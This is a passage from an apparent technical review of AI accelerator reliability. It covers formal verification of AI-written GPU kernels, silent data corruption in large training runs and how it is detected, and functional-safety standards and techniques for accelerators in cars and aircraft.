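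| LARK | Real numbers | 10 of 12 single operations and 5 of 5 combined operations, from a different benchmark |
| Browne and colleagues | 32-bit floating point | 22 of 30 selected KernelBench tasks proved both equivalent and safe |

Fast kernels need to reorder additions. Proofs over real numbers allow this, but they ignore rounding and overflow. For example, Volta and LARK would both accept a kernel that computed (a + b)x instead of ax + bx. LARK checks floating-point behaviour with a test on a GPU instead.

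Browne and colleagues' method catches errors that disappear when values are treated as real numbers. For example, one version of ReLU by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 returned negative zero where PyTorch returns ordinary zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrote a softmax that ignored NaN when looking for the largest score, and failed on all five attempts. But the method also makes the order of addition part of the specification, so a kernel that splits its sums differently from the reference fails even if it is equally accurate. It treats exponentials as unknown functions and assumes that PyTorch and the kernel compute them identically. A proof that the rounding error stays below a stated limit would suit fast kernels best, but none of the systems in the table provides one for its kernels.

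### Do proofs keep up with generated designs?

Chatterjee and colleagues warned in 2025 that people could not annotate kernels as fast as language models wrote them, and called this a "critical validation bottleneck". AI has since taken over much of the annotation. Browne and colleagues' run with Opus 5 took about nine hours for 30 tasks and used one workstation without a GPU, plus access to the model. This is far less effort than Intel's twenty person-years, although the kernels are tiny compared with the core of a processor.

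Proving larger kernels still takes a lot of compute. For LARK's five combined operations, Claude Opus 5.5 read an average of 107 million tokens per proof. GLM 5.3, a weaker model, proved only one of the five. A tuning program may try thousands of variants of a kernel, so proving each one separately would be impractical. Kuiper reduces the problem because one proof can cover a family of kernels with different tile sizes, number formats and memory layouts. Developers can also choose the fastest variant first and prove only that one.

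Specifications and hardware models are a better reason to expect a lasting bottleneck. LARK does not accept kernels that use bfloat16, 8-bit numbers, or the asynchronous copying and matrix instructions introduced with the H100. DeepSeek's 8-bit training relies on several of these. Each new feature needs a definition, which the researchers check by comparing it with a real GPU on random inputs. LARK also relies on an AI-written translation of the PyTorch program into Lean. The researchers test this translation but have not proved it correct, so a kernel that matches a faulty translation would still get a certificate. AI has made proofs much easier to write, but it has done less to establish that the specifications and hardware models behind them are accurate, and every undocumented change to a chip adds to that work.

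AI has begun to change chip designs as well. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a future TPU, and that TPU engineers had checked the change. Equivalence checking suits a small edit like this, because the old circuit serves as the specification. A circuit generated from an English description has no earlier circuit to be checked against. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (Chen, Ganesh and colleagues, 2026), which covers a 2024 workshop of chip designers and AI researchers, lists this kind of generation among the field's more ambitious efforts. Hardware designers are far scarcer than programmers, so there are also fewer people to review the results.

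AI can also help check hardware. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used an automated workflow to examine the part of Nvidia's open NVDLA accelerator that receives configuration commands. The workflow identified possible threats, wrote tests and sent 31 commands in simulation. Thirty reached the chip's internal units without a check that the sender had permission. This isn't necessarily a vulnerability, since the surrounding system may block unauthorized senders first. The researchers say AI's conclusions about hardware still need support from simulation and formal reasoning.

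### What a proof leaves out

Formal models leave out some failures. LARK assumes each kernel has unlimited memory, so it cannot detect a write beyond the space the host program has reserved. Driscoll and colleagues used Volta to check the AI-written convolution and found reads past the end of an array in the GPU's shared memory. Three generations of Nvidia chips silently returned zeros for such reads, and the kernel still gave the right answer. Nvidia doesn't document this behaviour, so later chips may not share it. Volta treats the reads as errors, which is the safer choice.

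A proof also describes a design rather than an individual chip. Two accelerators made from the same verified design can differ because one has a manufacturing defect or its circuits have slowed with age. A verified kernel can return wrong answers on the faulty one. In M, every instruction does what its definition says, and only measurements on the physical chip can show when this is no longer true of the chip.

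## How often do AI chips compute wrong results without warning, and what does it do to a model?

Faulty hardware sometimes produces a wrong result without signaling an error, which is called silent data corruption. This affects a large training run roughly every week or two. Most of these errors barely change the quality of the finished model, but a few ruin it. Standard hardware tests miss most of the defective chips found in training clusters.

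### Why chips start to make mistakes

*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes three causes of lasting faults. Some chips leave the factory with a defect that the manufacturer's tests missed. Others have a weak spot that fails early in their working life. Chips also wear out as heat and current gradually change their transistors and wires.

A defect can fix a wire permanently at 0 or 1, or it can slow a circuit down, which is harder to detect. Every circuit must finish before the next tick of the chip's clock, and at 2 gigahertz the ticks are 0.5 nanoseconds apart. An adder whose slowest path takes 0.46 nanoseconds meets this deadline. If ageing slows that path by 10 per cent, it takes 0.506 nanoseconds, and the next circuit reads the result before it is ready.

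Only some inputs use the slowest path. Adding 1 to the binary number 0111 gives 1000, and the carry has to pass through every position. Adding 1 to 1000 gives 1001 with no carry. A slow adder may get the first sum wrong and the second right. Lowering the voltage slows every circuit, so the same chip may fail at one voltage and pass at another. Designers therefore leave a safety margin. *The Quest for Reliable AI Accelerators* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives 15 per cent for ageing and 5 per cent for random variation as typical assumptions. Wide margins reduce speed or use more energy, so designers also try to keep them narrow.

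Error-correcting memory doesn't solve the problem, because it protects a number only while it is in memory. It stores extra check bits with each number, and the common version can correct one wrong bit and detect two. But if a faulty adder computes 2 + 3 = 6, the memory generates check bits for 6 and detects no error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) adds that such memory can also miss errors of three or more bits and errors on unprotected connections.

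### One device in a thousand

In July 2025, Meta put the rate of silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices. The historical rate for bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays was one per million. Meta gives no time period, so the simplest reading is that one device in a thousand is defective. If defects are independent, the chance that a job on n devices includes at least one is

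1 − 0.999ⁿ

If one device in 1,000 is defective, the chance that a job includes at least one defective device is 63 per cent for 1,000 devices and 98 per cent for 4,000. A job on 16,000 devices would include about 16 defective ones on average. A defective device doesn't necessarily corrupt the job, because the job may never give it the inputs that trigger the fault.

An early count of silent data corruption comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,000 Nvidia H100s, which Meta described in 2024. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites six unplanned interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a failure every 2.78 hours during the same training, with 1.4 per cent of failures caused by silent corruption. That is consistent with the first paper's figure, since it implies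 about 466 failures over 54 days, six or seven of them caused by silent corruption.

Counting interruptions misses errors that never stop the job. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, a system at the Chinese company ByteDance that checks calculations during training. In 35 million GPU-hours, it identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Google similarly estimated one every week or two for its Gemini models. ByteDance's rate per GPU-hour was nearly twice that for Llama 3, and only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so the Llama 3 count was probably too low. Removing faulty GPUs helped, and incidents fell from 13 in the first half of the period to five in the second.

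### Twenty-three defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues, from ByteDance and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. Ten had failed stress tests that used real workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training.

The disruption often looked like a software bug. In one job, a GPU miscounted the tokens going to each expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The program then crashed at a later, correct line of code because two arrays had different sizes. In another case, engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. The loss, a measure of prediction error that should fall during training, jumped in six of the runs, but at different steps. A code error would normally have caused the jump at the same step each time.

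Age affected silent errors in GPUs more than the researchers had expected from work on ordinary processors. Tests before deployment caught 25 per cent of the confirmed cases. Another 25 per cent appeared within two months of deployment, 10 per cent within six months, and 40 per cent after about a year. Once a GPU began making silent errors, it usually made more of them over time. Its temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts still looked normal.

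Whether a faulty chip gave a wrong result depended on the operation, the number format and the input values. Four GPUs with faults in matrix multiplication all gave correct results in fp16 and bfloat16 but failed in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. On another machine, Lei and colleagues found that one matrix unit gave wrong answers while the ordinary cores beside it handled the same inputs correctly. In another of their cases, a faulty GPU repeated one multiplication about 920,000 times and occasionally returned nearly zero, infinity or a number with the wrong sign instead of the correct −8.58 × 10²⁰. Scaling the inputs could make the errors disappear.

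Standard tests miss many defective chips. In the ByteDance study, hardware diagnostic tools caught 30 per cent of the confirmed defective GPUs, and a stress test called GPU-Burn caught 20 per cent. A method that searches for inputs likely to reveal faults caught 37.5 per cent. When engineers reran the work that had raised the alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in 100 million attempts, so no test of fixed length can reliably catch both.

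These scores are low partly because earlier screening had already removed the faulty GPUs that were easier to detect. Lei and colleagues report that a vendor's tests caught only two of eight faulty machines, compared with about 70 per cent in earlier work. They attribute the gap to the strict stress tests that all eight had passed before joining the cluster. A GPU that passes a test may also fail later. One with a memory fault passed every offline test after a reboot, then failed again a month later.

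### Finding the chip by replaying the work

Zheng and colleagues repeat the exact training work that went wrong. Their system, SDCHunter, requires training to be bitwise reproducible, so that any difference between two runs points to a fault. ByteDance fixes the random seeds, the kernels and the order of communication in all its production training, which changed the time per step by less than 0.01 per cent. Unlike a server that answers users, a training job doesn't have to handle a constantly changing number of requests.

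When the loss jumps or a job crashes unexpectedly, the diagnosis goes as follows:

1. The system reloads the latest checkpoint and divides the cluster into two halves, which train on the same data.
2. It compares short fingerprints of the numbers that pass between stages of the model. Two healthy halves match exactly. If they differ and it is unclear which is wrong, a third group of spare machines repeats the work.
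3. Engineers remove the suspicious group of machines, and training resumes on the rest within an hour.
4. Away from the main job, the suspicious group and a healthy one repeat the faulty step. The system compares their results layer by layer until it finds the first difference, which identifies the kernel and the GPU.

By mid-2026, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs. It scored 100 per cent on the confirmed cases, but this is weak evidence of how well it works because the list of confirmed cases depends largely on SDCHunter itself. It scored 91 per cent on artificial faults.

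Simpler ways of detecting these errors have drawbacks. Checking the output of every kernel adds 684 per cent to the running time. The extra instructions also made errors less frequent on two GPUs, much as debugging tools can make a compiler bug disappear. Testing on a smaller cluster changes the kernels and how the work is split, and these changes altered the loss more than a faulty GPU did.

SDCHunter starts only when something looks wrong, but many errors can go unnoticed. When Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values during training by up to 10 per cent, the loss at first differed by less than 5 per cent, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

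### Training on defective machines

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. The two servers in each pair ran the same training program, compiled with XLA so that healthy servers always produced identical bits. Three of the 15 made no errors in the first experiment. On the worst server, nearly 3 per cent of the outputs from the attention layers were wrong, while on several others fewer than one in 100 million were. Some values were wrong by a factor of more than 100.

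The effect on each training step was much smaller. Training adjusts the weights according to a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction and size of each change. When the researchers reset the weights after every step to stop errors building up, the gradient on a defective server differed from the correct one by at most 5.1 per cent.

Without the resets, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model drifted steadily away from those on the healthy server, yet the loss on the two servers stayed almost identical over 2,500 steps. The weights drifted at a similar rate on most servers, although some servers made millions of times more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and training itself then widens the difference between the weights.

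A model trained on a defective server can differ from one trained on a healthy server without being worse. The researchers also fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model from Mistral on six sets of multiple-choice questions. On a reading test called CosmosQA, most models from defective servers gave different answers from the healthy server's model on 3 to 6 per cent of questions. Changing the order of the training data on a healthy server changed 6.7 per cent of answers. The models from defective servers were also usually about as accurate as the healthy server's model.

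On one server, however, the model's loss jumped near the end of training on CosmosQA, and the finished model scored zero, compared with 91 per cent on a healthy server. Two other servers had similar jumps earlier in training and recovered. The server that produced the failed model gave a normal result on a set of mathematics questions, so a successful run is weak evidence that a server is healthy.

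Follow-up experiments on 12 defective servers suggest that the damage depends heavily on how stable the training is. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. At a moderate rate, the worst final loss was only 0.17 per cent above normal. At a rate ten times higher, five servers did noticeably worse and training on one collapsed. Another server made no errors with the standard model but produced invalid values (NaN) with a model that had wider layers. Skipping the steps that contained NaN didn't save that run.

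### Adding faults on purpose

Researchers can't choose where a defective chip makes errors, so Altenbernd and colleagues introduced errors themselves. They trained models of 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights on a healthy Nvidia L40S and flipped chosen bits in the inputs to its matrix instructions.

Only bit flips in the exponent measurably affected the loss. In bfloat16, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the highest exponent bit gives 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flips in the highest exponent bits often produced NaN. Flips in lower exponent bits caused jumps in the loss, especially when they occurred in the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

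A common safeguard reduced the damage but had a weakness. Developers usually limit the overall size of the gradient by multiplying it by

limit ÷ size

whenever the size exceeds the limit. If a fault makes the size infinite, the result is zero and the optimiser ignores the whole batch. In a job spread over thousands of GPUs, one faulty chip could therefore waste a step for all of them.

The effect depended heavily on how often faults occurred. After 1,000 steps, the smallest model's loss was 4.30 both without faults and with faults in one step out of a thousand, but 7.38 with a fault at every step. Altenbernd and colleagues describe their fault rates as stress tests, well above those in real clusters.

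They also tested a remedy: repeating the latest training step whenever the weights changed by an unusually large amount. Faults about once every 100 steps raised the 1.3-billion-weight model's final loss from 3.26 to 3.34, and repeating the suspicious steps brought it back to 3.26. Detection added about 1 per cent to the running time. However, the researchers switched the faults off during the repeated steps, and a real defective chip might make the same mistake again.

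The experiments on defective hardware and those with artificial faults produced the same main symptoms: jumps in the loss, NaN in some runs, and weights that drifted even when the loss looked normal. Altenbernd and colleagues saw this drift in every kernel they tested, including those where the faults had no clear effect on the loss.

Small changes in the loss can still be misleading. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two models with about 130 million weights. Errors in most parts of the forward pass made the loss jump sharply, but the jumps faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which attention uses to decide how much each token should influence another, barely changed the loss at first but left it furthest from normal at the end. The step that turns attention scores into probabilities shrinks the visible error, but the model still learns from the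 wrong tokens. Xia and colleagues therefore compute queries and keys twice and check the other parts with methods that need less computation.

Tyagi and colleagues, some of whom work at Nvidia, made artificial faults more realistic by simulating defects in the H100's circuit design. A fault in a matrix unit corrupted small patches of the result, while one in a cache corrupted a whole row. Across 7,664 training runs, they found that models withstand infrequent faults, but even moderate rates of faults in certain circuits and number formats can make training collapse.

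### Wrong answers to users

A defective chip that serves a finished model can affect everyone whose requests it handles, though it can't damage the weights through training. Li and colleagues found that errors do more harm while a model reads the prompt than while it writes the answer. Calculations followed by normalisation were the most sensitive, and a few large errors in them severely reduced accuracy.

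The normalisation formula suggests why. Suppose a token's list has 7,000 values of about 1, and a fault changes one of them to 10,000. The root mean square rises from about 1 to about 120. Normalisation divides every value by this number, so one error shrinks the other 6,999 values to less than a hundredth of their proper size. Larger models may be no safer, since Altenbernd and colleagues cite earlier research in which size did not improve resistance to random bit flips.

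There is less evidence about the effects on safety. Meta warns that silent errors during inference can bypass privacy and integrity policies, but gives no measurements. Such a bypass is plausible, since a filter that blocks requests scoring above 0.9 would let one through if a fault reduced its score to 0.1. Because many faults depend on the data, the same request might get past the filter repeatedly on the same chip, even if every test request gave the right result. The training experiments measured loss and accuracy, and a model could do well on both after it had stopped refusing some requests. NVIDIA's *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*, the description of a conference talk, calls the effects on large-scale training and inference "poorly understood".

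### Checking a multiplication with sums

Running every calculation twice would catch many errors, but it roughly doubles the work. Some vehicles accept that cost and duplicate their hardware. For matrix multiplication there is a cheaper check, because the sum of each row of the result can be worked out in two ways. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

Their product is

AB = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

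and its rows add up to 41 and 93. To get the same sums without using the product, first add up the rows of B, which gives 11 and 15. Then multiply A by those two numbers:

- 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41
- 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93

If a faulty chip returns 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97, so the check fails. The same method gives expected column sums of 62 and 72, but the second column of the faulty result adds up to 76. The error must be where the second row and second column meet, and since both sums are 4 too high, the correct value is 50.

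The check adds little computation for large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and checking the rows takes about 17 million more. The row check can miss two errors in the same row if they cancel out, but the column check would normally catch them.

Rounding complicates this, because the two calculations add numbers in different orders and can differ slightly on a healthy chip. The check must therefore allow some difference. Ma and colleagues used the limit

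k × u × ‖A‖ × ‖B‖

where k is the number of products in each sum, u is the relative gap between neighbouring numbers in the format, and ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ are the largest row sums, ignoring signs. In the example, k is 2 and the row sums are 7 and 15. In 32-bit arithmetic the limit is about 0.000025. In bfloat16 it is about 1.6, so the check would catch a change from 50 to 54 but miss a change from 50 to 51.

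The formula also assumes that k × u is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, k × u is about 0.0005 in 32-bit arithmetic but 32 in bfloat16. When Ma and colleagues tried the check in bfloat16, it raised false alarms on healthy servers. In 32-bit arithmetic, it regularly flagged errors on only one of the defective servers. Many errors may have been too small to exceed the limit or occurred outside matrix multiplication. The check may also have put less load on the chips and so triggered fewer faults.

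Matrix units multiply bfloat16 numbers but usually keep the running total in 32 bits and round it to bfloat16 only at the end. In AEGIS, Lei and colleagues made the check work by summing each row from the 32-bit totals, before that rounding. In tests with errors about as large as the normal rounding difference, this version caught 98 per cent of them and the bfloat16 version caught none. The bfloat16 version needed errors about 10,000 times larger to match it.

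The right tolerance therefore depends on how the chip accumulates and rounds. A unit that keeps only 13 binary places, as the H100 does for some 8-bit instructions, needs a looser tolerance than one that keeps 25. AEGIS learns the usual difference during training, so it can be used without knowing these details. It raises the tolerance after an alarm and lowers it after a period without alarms. It repeats each suspicious calculation and reports a fault only if the two results differ in any bit.

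Many training programs save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them during the backward pass. AEGIS also compares fingerprints of the two versions, which should match exactly. This comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents, including faults in operations that the row check doesn't cover. In production, AEGIS applied the row check to only a sample of multiplications, and the whole system slowed training by 0.86 per cent. Later searches found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't monitor.

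### Chips that tolerate small errors

Co-design can also make a chip cheaper to run by allowing some calculations to be wrong. Li and colleagues describe several such designs, which they call cross-layer because they account for everything from the transistors to the model's accuracy.

One tool calculates how much each transistor will slow down under a given program, instead of assuming the worst for all of them. For matrix multiplication, it allowed a clock speed 19 per cent above the conventional limit, compared with 10 per cent for an earlier tool with fixed margins. Another method groups weights by sign, changing the order in which a chip adds up products so that the running total crosses zero less often. Each crossing can change almost every bit at once (in 8 bits, −1 is 11111111 and 0 is 00000000), which uses the slowest paths. The reordering doesn't change the correct answer, and it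 reduced timing errors by a factor of 7.8 on average in two image-recognition models.

A third design lowers the voltage until errors occur, and repeats a calculation only when the errors are bad enough to push the model's accuracy below a chosen level. It adds checksum circuits to a systolic array like those in Google's TPUs, along with a unit that tracks the number and size of the errors. These additions increased area by 1.4 per cent and power use by 1.8 per cent. In tests on parts of two language models, the design used 23 and 24 per cent less energy than earlier protection methods.

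Tolerating errors can also hide a failing chip. Defective GPUs tend to get worse, and small errors may be the only early sign. If a chip makes small errors by design, engineers would have to distinguish those from errors caused by a new defect. Finding faults by replay would also be harder. SDCHunter treats any difference in the bits as evidence of a fault, so a healthy chip running at reduced voltage would fail its test.

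Which errors can be ignored also depends on whether the chip is used for training or inference. Li and colleagues class the query and key calculations as resilient, and their measurements support this for inference. But Xia and colleagues found that errors in these calculations did the most lasting damage during training. Tolerating errors that are safe to ignore in inference could therefore be harmful if the same chip is later used for training.

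The error-tracking unit could help with the first problem. It already measures the errors it leaves uncorrected, so a chip maker could have it report them to the operator, ideally in a common industry format. A rising count would then reveal an ageing chip before its errors became large enough to trigger a repair.

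## Can AI accelerators be trusted in cars, aircraft and other safety-critical machines?

When a GPU fails in one of ByteDance's training runs, the company can take up to an hour to resume and loses only time and money. A car that is about to hit something has to respond much faster. Makers of machines that can injure people therefore practise functional safety, which means they assume hardware will fail and control what happens next. They have to list the ways each part can fail, show what share of those faults the system detects, and show that it responds before a fault causes harm.

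### What the rules require

The main standard for cars is ISO 26262. Under it, engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still prevent an accident. The grade is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Chips for driver assistance typically have to meet ASIL-B to ASIL-D, according to *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026), an article about new Chinese safety rules.

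Nabil, Saied and colleagues define two quantities used in the calculations in *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*. The base failure rate is the number of random failures in a billion hours of operation. Diagnostic coverage is the share of possible faults that a safety mechanism detects. An accelerator with a base rate of 200 and coverage of 90 per cent would have 20 undetected faults per billion hours. A million cars driven for 400 hours a year total 400 million hours, so about eight of them would develop an undetected fault each year. With 99 per cent coverage, fewer than one would.

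The standard also allows for faults that do no harm. Its main hardware measure is

single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of dangerous faults that nothing detects ÷ rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware)

The 2018 edition sets targets of at least 90 per cent for ASIL-B, 97 per cent for ASIL-C and 99 per cent for ASIL-D. It has separate targets for faults in the safety mechanisms themselves, because those faults do no harm until something else fails.

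Detection also has to be fast. A car at 108 kilometres an hour travels 3 metres in a tenth of a second. If a fault becomes dangerous in that time, a check that takes a second is too slow, even if it finds every fault.

Chip makers usually don't know which car a chip will end up in, so they design it for an assumed use and record their assumptions in a safety manual. The car maker and its suppliers must then confirm that the assumptions hold in the actual vehicle. According to engineers at the chip maker NOVOSENSE, quoted by 董, a chip maker may assume that a separate device will monitor the chip, while the finished system relies on a monitor inside the chip. The calculated detection rates then no longer apply.

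Three mandatory Chinese standards, covering emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving, now require a review of such documents for vehicle approval, alongside track and road tests. Road tests can't reproduce most faults inside a chip, so they can't replace the documents. Car regulation thus pushes chip makers to write down how their hardware and software depend on each other.

### The rules for AI are unfinished

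ISO 26262 predates the widespread use of neural networks in cars. ISO (2024) published a supplement, ISO/PAS 8800, which covers random hardware errors, design mistakes and cases where a model's output isn't good enough even though nothing is broken. It is a Publicly Available Specification, a preliminary document, and ISO decided in February 2026 to revise it. In October ISO registered projects for the first two parts of a full international standard. Part 1 will cover definitions, and part 2 will contain general requirements for any AI technology. ISO leaves the detailed rules for machine learning to later parts.

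ISO is also revising its guidelines for applying ISO 26262 to chips. The comment period on the second working draft closed in March 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) predicted that the new edition of the whole standard would not appear before 2027.

Aviation is at a similar stage. SAE International's G-34 committee and its European counterpart, EUROCAE's WG-114, have worked together since 2019 on a standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) then gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In early December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December, with supporting reports to follow in June 2027.

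EASA, the European aviation regulator, has proposed rules on trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the public comment period closed in March and that EASA had not answered the comments by September. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and a second proposal will adapt it to particular areas of aviation.

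A trained network with fixed weights and fixed kernels can give exactly the same output, bit for bit, every time it gets the same input, and an aircraft maker can require this. It is much harder to show that the network will be right about a scene that was not in its training or test data. EUROCAE mixes up these two problems when it describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other aircraft software.

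### Two processors in step

The traditional protection for a safety-critical processor is lockstep, in which two processors run the same instructions, at most two clock cycles apart, and a circuit compares their outputs. *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee* (Doran and Veljanovska, 2024) gives the example of anti-lock brakes. If the two processors disagree, the unit resets, and the driver brakes without its help until it restarts. This suits a small controller and a random disturbance that is gone after the restart.

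Running duplicate chips and comparing their results suits a large accelerator badly. A second copy of the chip roughly doubles the area and power, and a third, added to allow a majority vote, triples them. The response to a fault is also too crude. Doran and Veljanovska argue that nobody would want a whole safety system to shut down because one of 128 processing elements failed. Two GPUs also schedule their work independently, so the system has to wait for both to finish before it can compare results. The comparison is simple only if both add their numbers in the same order.

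Running the calculation twice on one chip needs no extra hardware but doubles the time, and a permanent fault may produce the same wrong answer twice. Even if the chip detects the fault, it has no working copy of the hardware to continue with.

Designers therefore try to protect only the computations that matter for safety. Doran and Veljanovska built a prototype around recognising stop signs. A stop sign is an octagon, so the system accepts the network's answer "stop sign" only if a separate, reliably executed check finds eight corners. The check measures the distance from the centre of the shape to its edge all the way round, which gives a curve with eight peaks for an octagon, and compares a simplified version of that curve with the expected one. The early layer that finds edges also runs reliably. It performs each multiplication twice and repeats it if the results differ, so an error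 means redoing one multiplication instead of reprocessing the whole image. The remaining layers run once, as does the processing of signs that aren't safety-critical, such as parking restrictions.

The researchers set one of the network's 96 first-layer filters to a standard edge detector. This didn't substantially change accuracy in their first trial, but when they replaced each filter in turn, the network's confidence in "stop sign" varied considerably. They also cite earlier work which concluded that duplicating only some layers can't guarantee a reliable result. Their octagon check partly addresses this problem because it doesn't depend on the unprotected layers. It can reject a false stop sign, but someone still has to decide what the car should do when the check finds an octagon and the network reports something else.

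Plausibility checks take even fewer resources. The system might reject a detected pedestrian who appears to move 20 metres between two video frames, or cap any intermediate value above the largest one seen in training. Capping hides a fault that rejection would reveal. It also uses memory bandwidth, because the chip has to load the limits along with the weights. Neither method detects a wrong answer that looks reasonable.

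Software self-tests run known inputs through the chip and compare the outputs with stored answers. Boorom (2026), in *Functional Safety Whitepaper*, calls both periodic software tests and lockstep impractical for AI accelerators, and recommends selective duplication, statistical monitoring and designs that keep working at reduced performance. The article promotes Siemens' own methods, but evidence from data centres supports its criticism of software tests. Standard diagnostics there missed most of the defective GPUs because many faults appear only with particular inputs. Self-tests can still find a multiplier that has failed completely.

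### Breaking a chip on purpose

A manufacturer can't wait for enough real failures to measure diagnostic coverage, so engineers inject faults and count how many the safety mechanisms detect. They want to do this before the chip exists, while they can still change the design. But a software safety mechanism can't run without a processor, an operating system and a driver, which are usually ready only near the end of the project.

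Nabil and colleagues at Siemens presented a way round this at the DVCon Europe conference in 2025. The circuit under test runs on an emulator, a large machine that can imitate a chip's wiring, and the rest of the system runs as an ordinary virtual computer. The program first records a fault-free run. Then, for each fault on its list, it resets the design, fixes one signal at 0 or 1, runs the software, removes the fault and compares the outcome with the fault-free run.

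They tried it on two very different devices. The first was a controller for SPI, a simple connection between chips, which has no part in neural-network arithmetic. They fixed 41 signals at 0 and then at 1, giving 82 faults:

| Safety mechanism in the SPI driver | Faults detected |
|---|---|
| Time limit on each transfer | 44.0% |
| Checksum | 48.7% |
| Reading data back after sending it | 65.0% |
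| Checksum and time limit | 91.4% |
| Reading back and time limit | 96.3% |

The pairs do well because the two checks in each catch different faults. A checksum detects corrupted data, but only a time limit detects a transfer that never finishes. The best pair missed three of the 82 faults.

The second device was NVDLA, Nvidia's open accelerator design, running a small image-recognition network. One fault reduced accuracy by about 10 per cent, and 32 simultaneous faults reduced it by 95 per cent. One sentence in the paper calls the 10 per cent a detection rate, but the abstract and the conference slides call it a loss of accuracy. The study therefore gives no clear figure for the accelerator's diagnostic coverage, and the 96.3 per cent applies only to the SPI controller.

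According to the slides in *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, by Makram, Nabil and colleagues, a campaign of 1,000 faults takes one day, compared with two weeks if the emulator imitates the whole system. Ordinary simulation is about 1,000 times slower than the new method, so it would take nearly three years. The researchers had about 1,500 NVDLA signals and registers to choose from, and classifying one image took 1 minute 24 seconds. At that speed, 1,028 images fit in a day, or roughly one per fault. If they tested the accelerator with one image per fault, the "accuracy loss" may be the share of runs in which the answer changed, which would also explain why the paper once calls it detection.

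Detecting most signals stuck at 0 or 1 is weak evidence of detecting the faults that are hardest to catch in data centres, such as those in circuits slowed by age. These experiments also require the circuit design. Nvidia published the design of NVDLA, but for most accelerators only the vendor could repeat the experiments.

### Why a GPU's worst case is hard to bound

A braking system fails if a correct answer arrives too late. Engineers therefore need to know the worst-case execution time, an upper limit that holds for every possible input and machine state. The longest time seen in testing doesn't establish that limit, because the tests may have missed a slower case.

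Caches are one reason the upper limit on a program's running time is hard to find. A program might make 10,000 reads one after another, each taking 30 clock cycles if the data is in the cache and 500 if it isn't. At one billion cycles per second, the reads would take between 0.3 and 5 milliseconds in total. The actual time depends on what the program and others sharing the cache did earlier. An engineer who can't work that out has to assume 5 milliseconds, which leaves most of the chip's speed unused.

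Sharing makes this worse because the processor cores compete for the same caches and memory connections, so a program that handles camera images can slow down one that plans the route. *RTGPU* (2025), a review of research on real-time computing with GPUs, adds that a transfer between the main processor and the GPU can't be interrupted once it has begun. It also describes how kernels that run at the same time delay one another, and how several levels of scheduling in Nvidia's software make the delay vary.

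Even the order in which programs get the GPU was hard to analyse for a long time. By default, Nvidia's driver gives each program a slice of time in turn. Suppose an urgent task needs five slices of one millisecond while three other programs are waiting. It may have to wait 3 milliseconds before each slice, so 5 milliseconds of work can take 20. *GCAPS* (2024) presents what its researchers believe was the first formal analysis of the worst case under this default. They also changed the driver so that an urgent task can interrupt the others, which in this example would cut the total to about 5 milliseconds plus the time needed to switch between programs.

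Restricting what the GPU may do can also help. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism*, add rules about which kernels must finish before others start and adjust how much of the chip each one uses, to prevent the overlaps that are hardest to predict. Their method cut the worst-case time by up to 32.8 per cent compared with existing methods, and the measured time by up to 21.3 per cent. However, analyses of this kind usually start from a worst-case time for each kernel, and on a chip with undocumented caches and schedulers that number tends to come from measurement.

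### A chip with nothing left to decide

The company Groq removed the causes of the variation instead. *Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) introduced Groq's Tensor Streaming Processor (TSP), which has no caches and no hardware that decides at run time what to do next. Groq (2022) lists the "reactive components" it left out, including the arbiters that settle which of two requests goes first. The compiler makes all these decisions before the program starts.

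The chip is a row of slices, some for memory and others for arithmetic. Data moves along the row at one slice per clock cycle and never waits. The compiler has to make each number arrive at the right slice in the exact cycle when an instruction will use it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TauLang*, write the condition as

t(P) + d(P) + 1 + h = t(C) + s(C)

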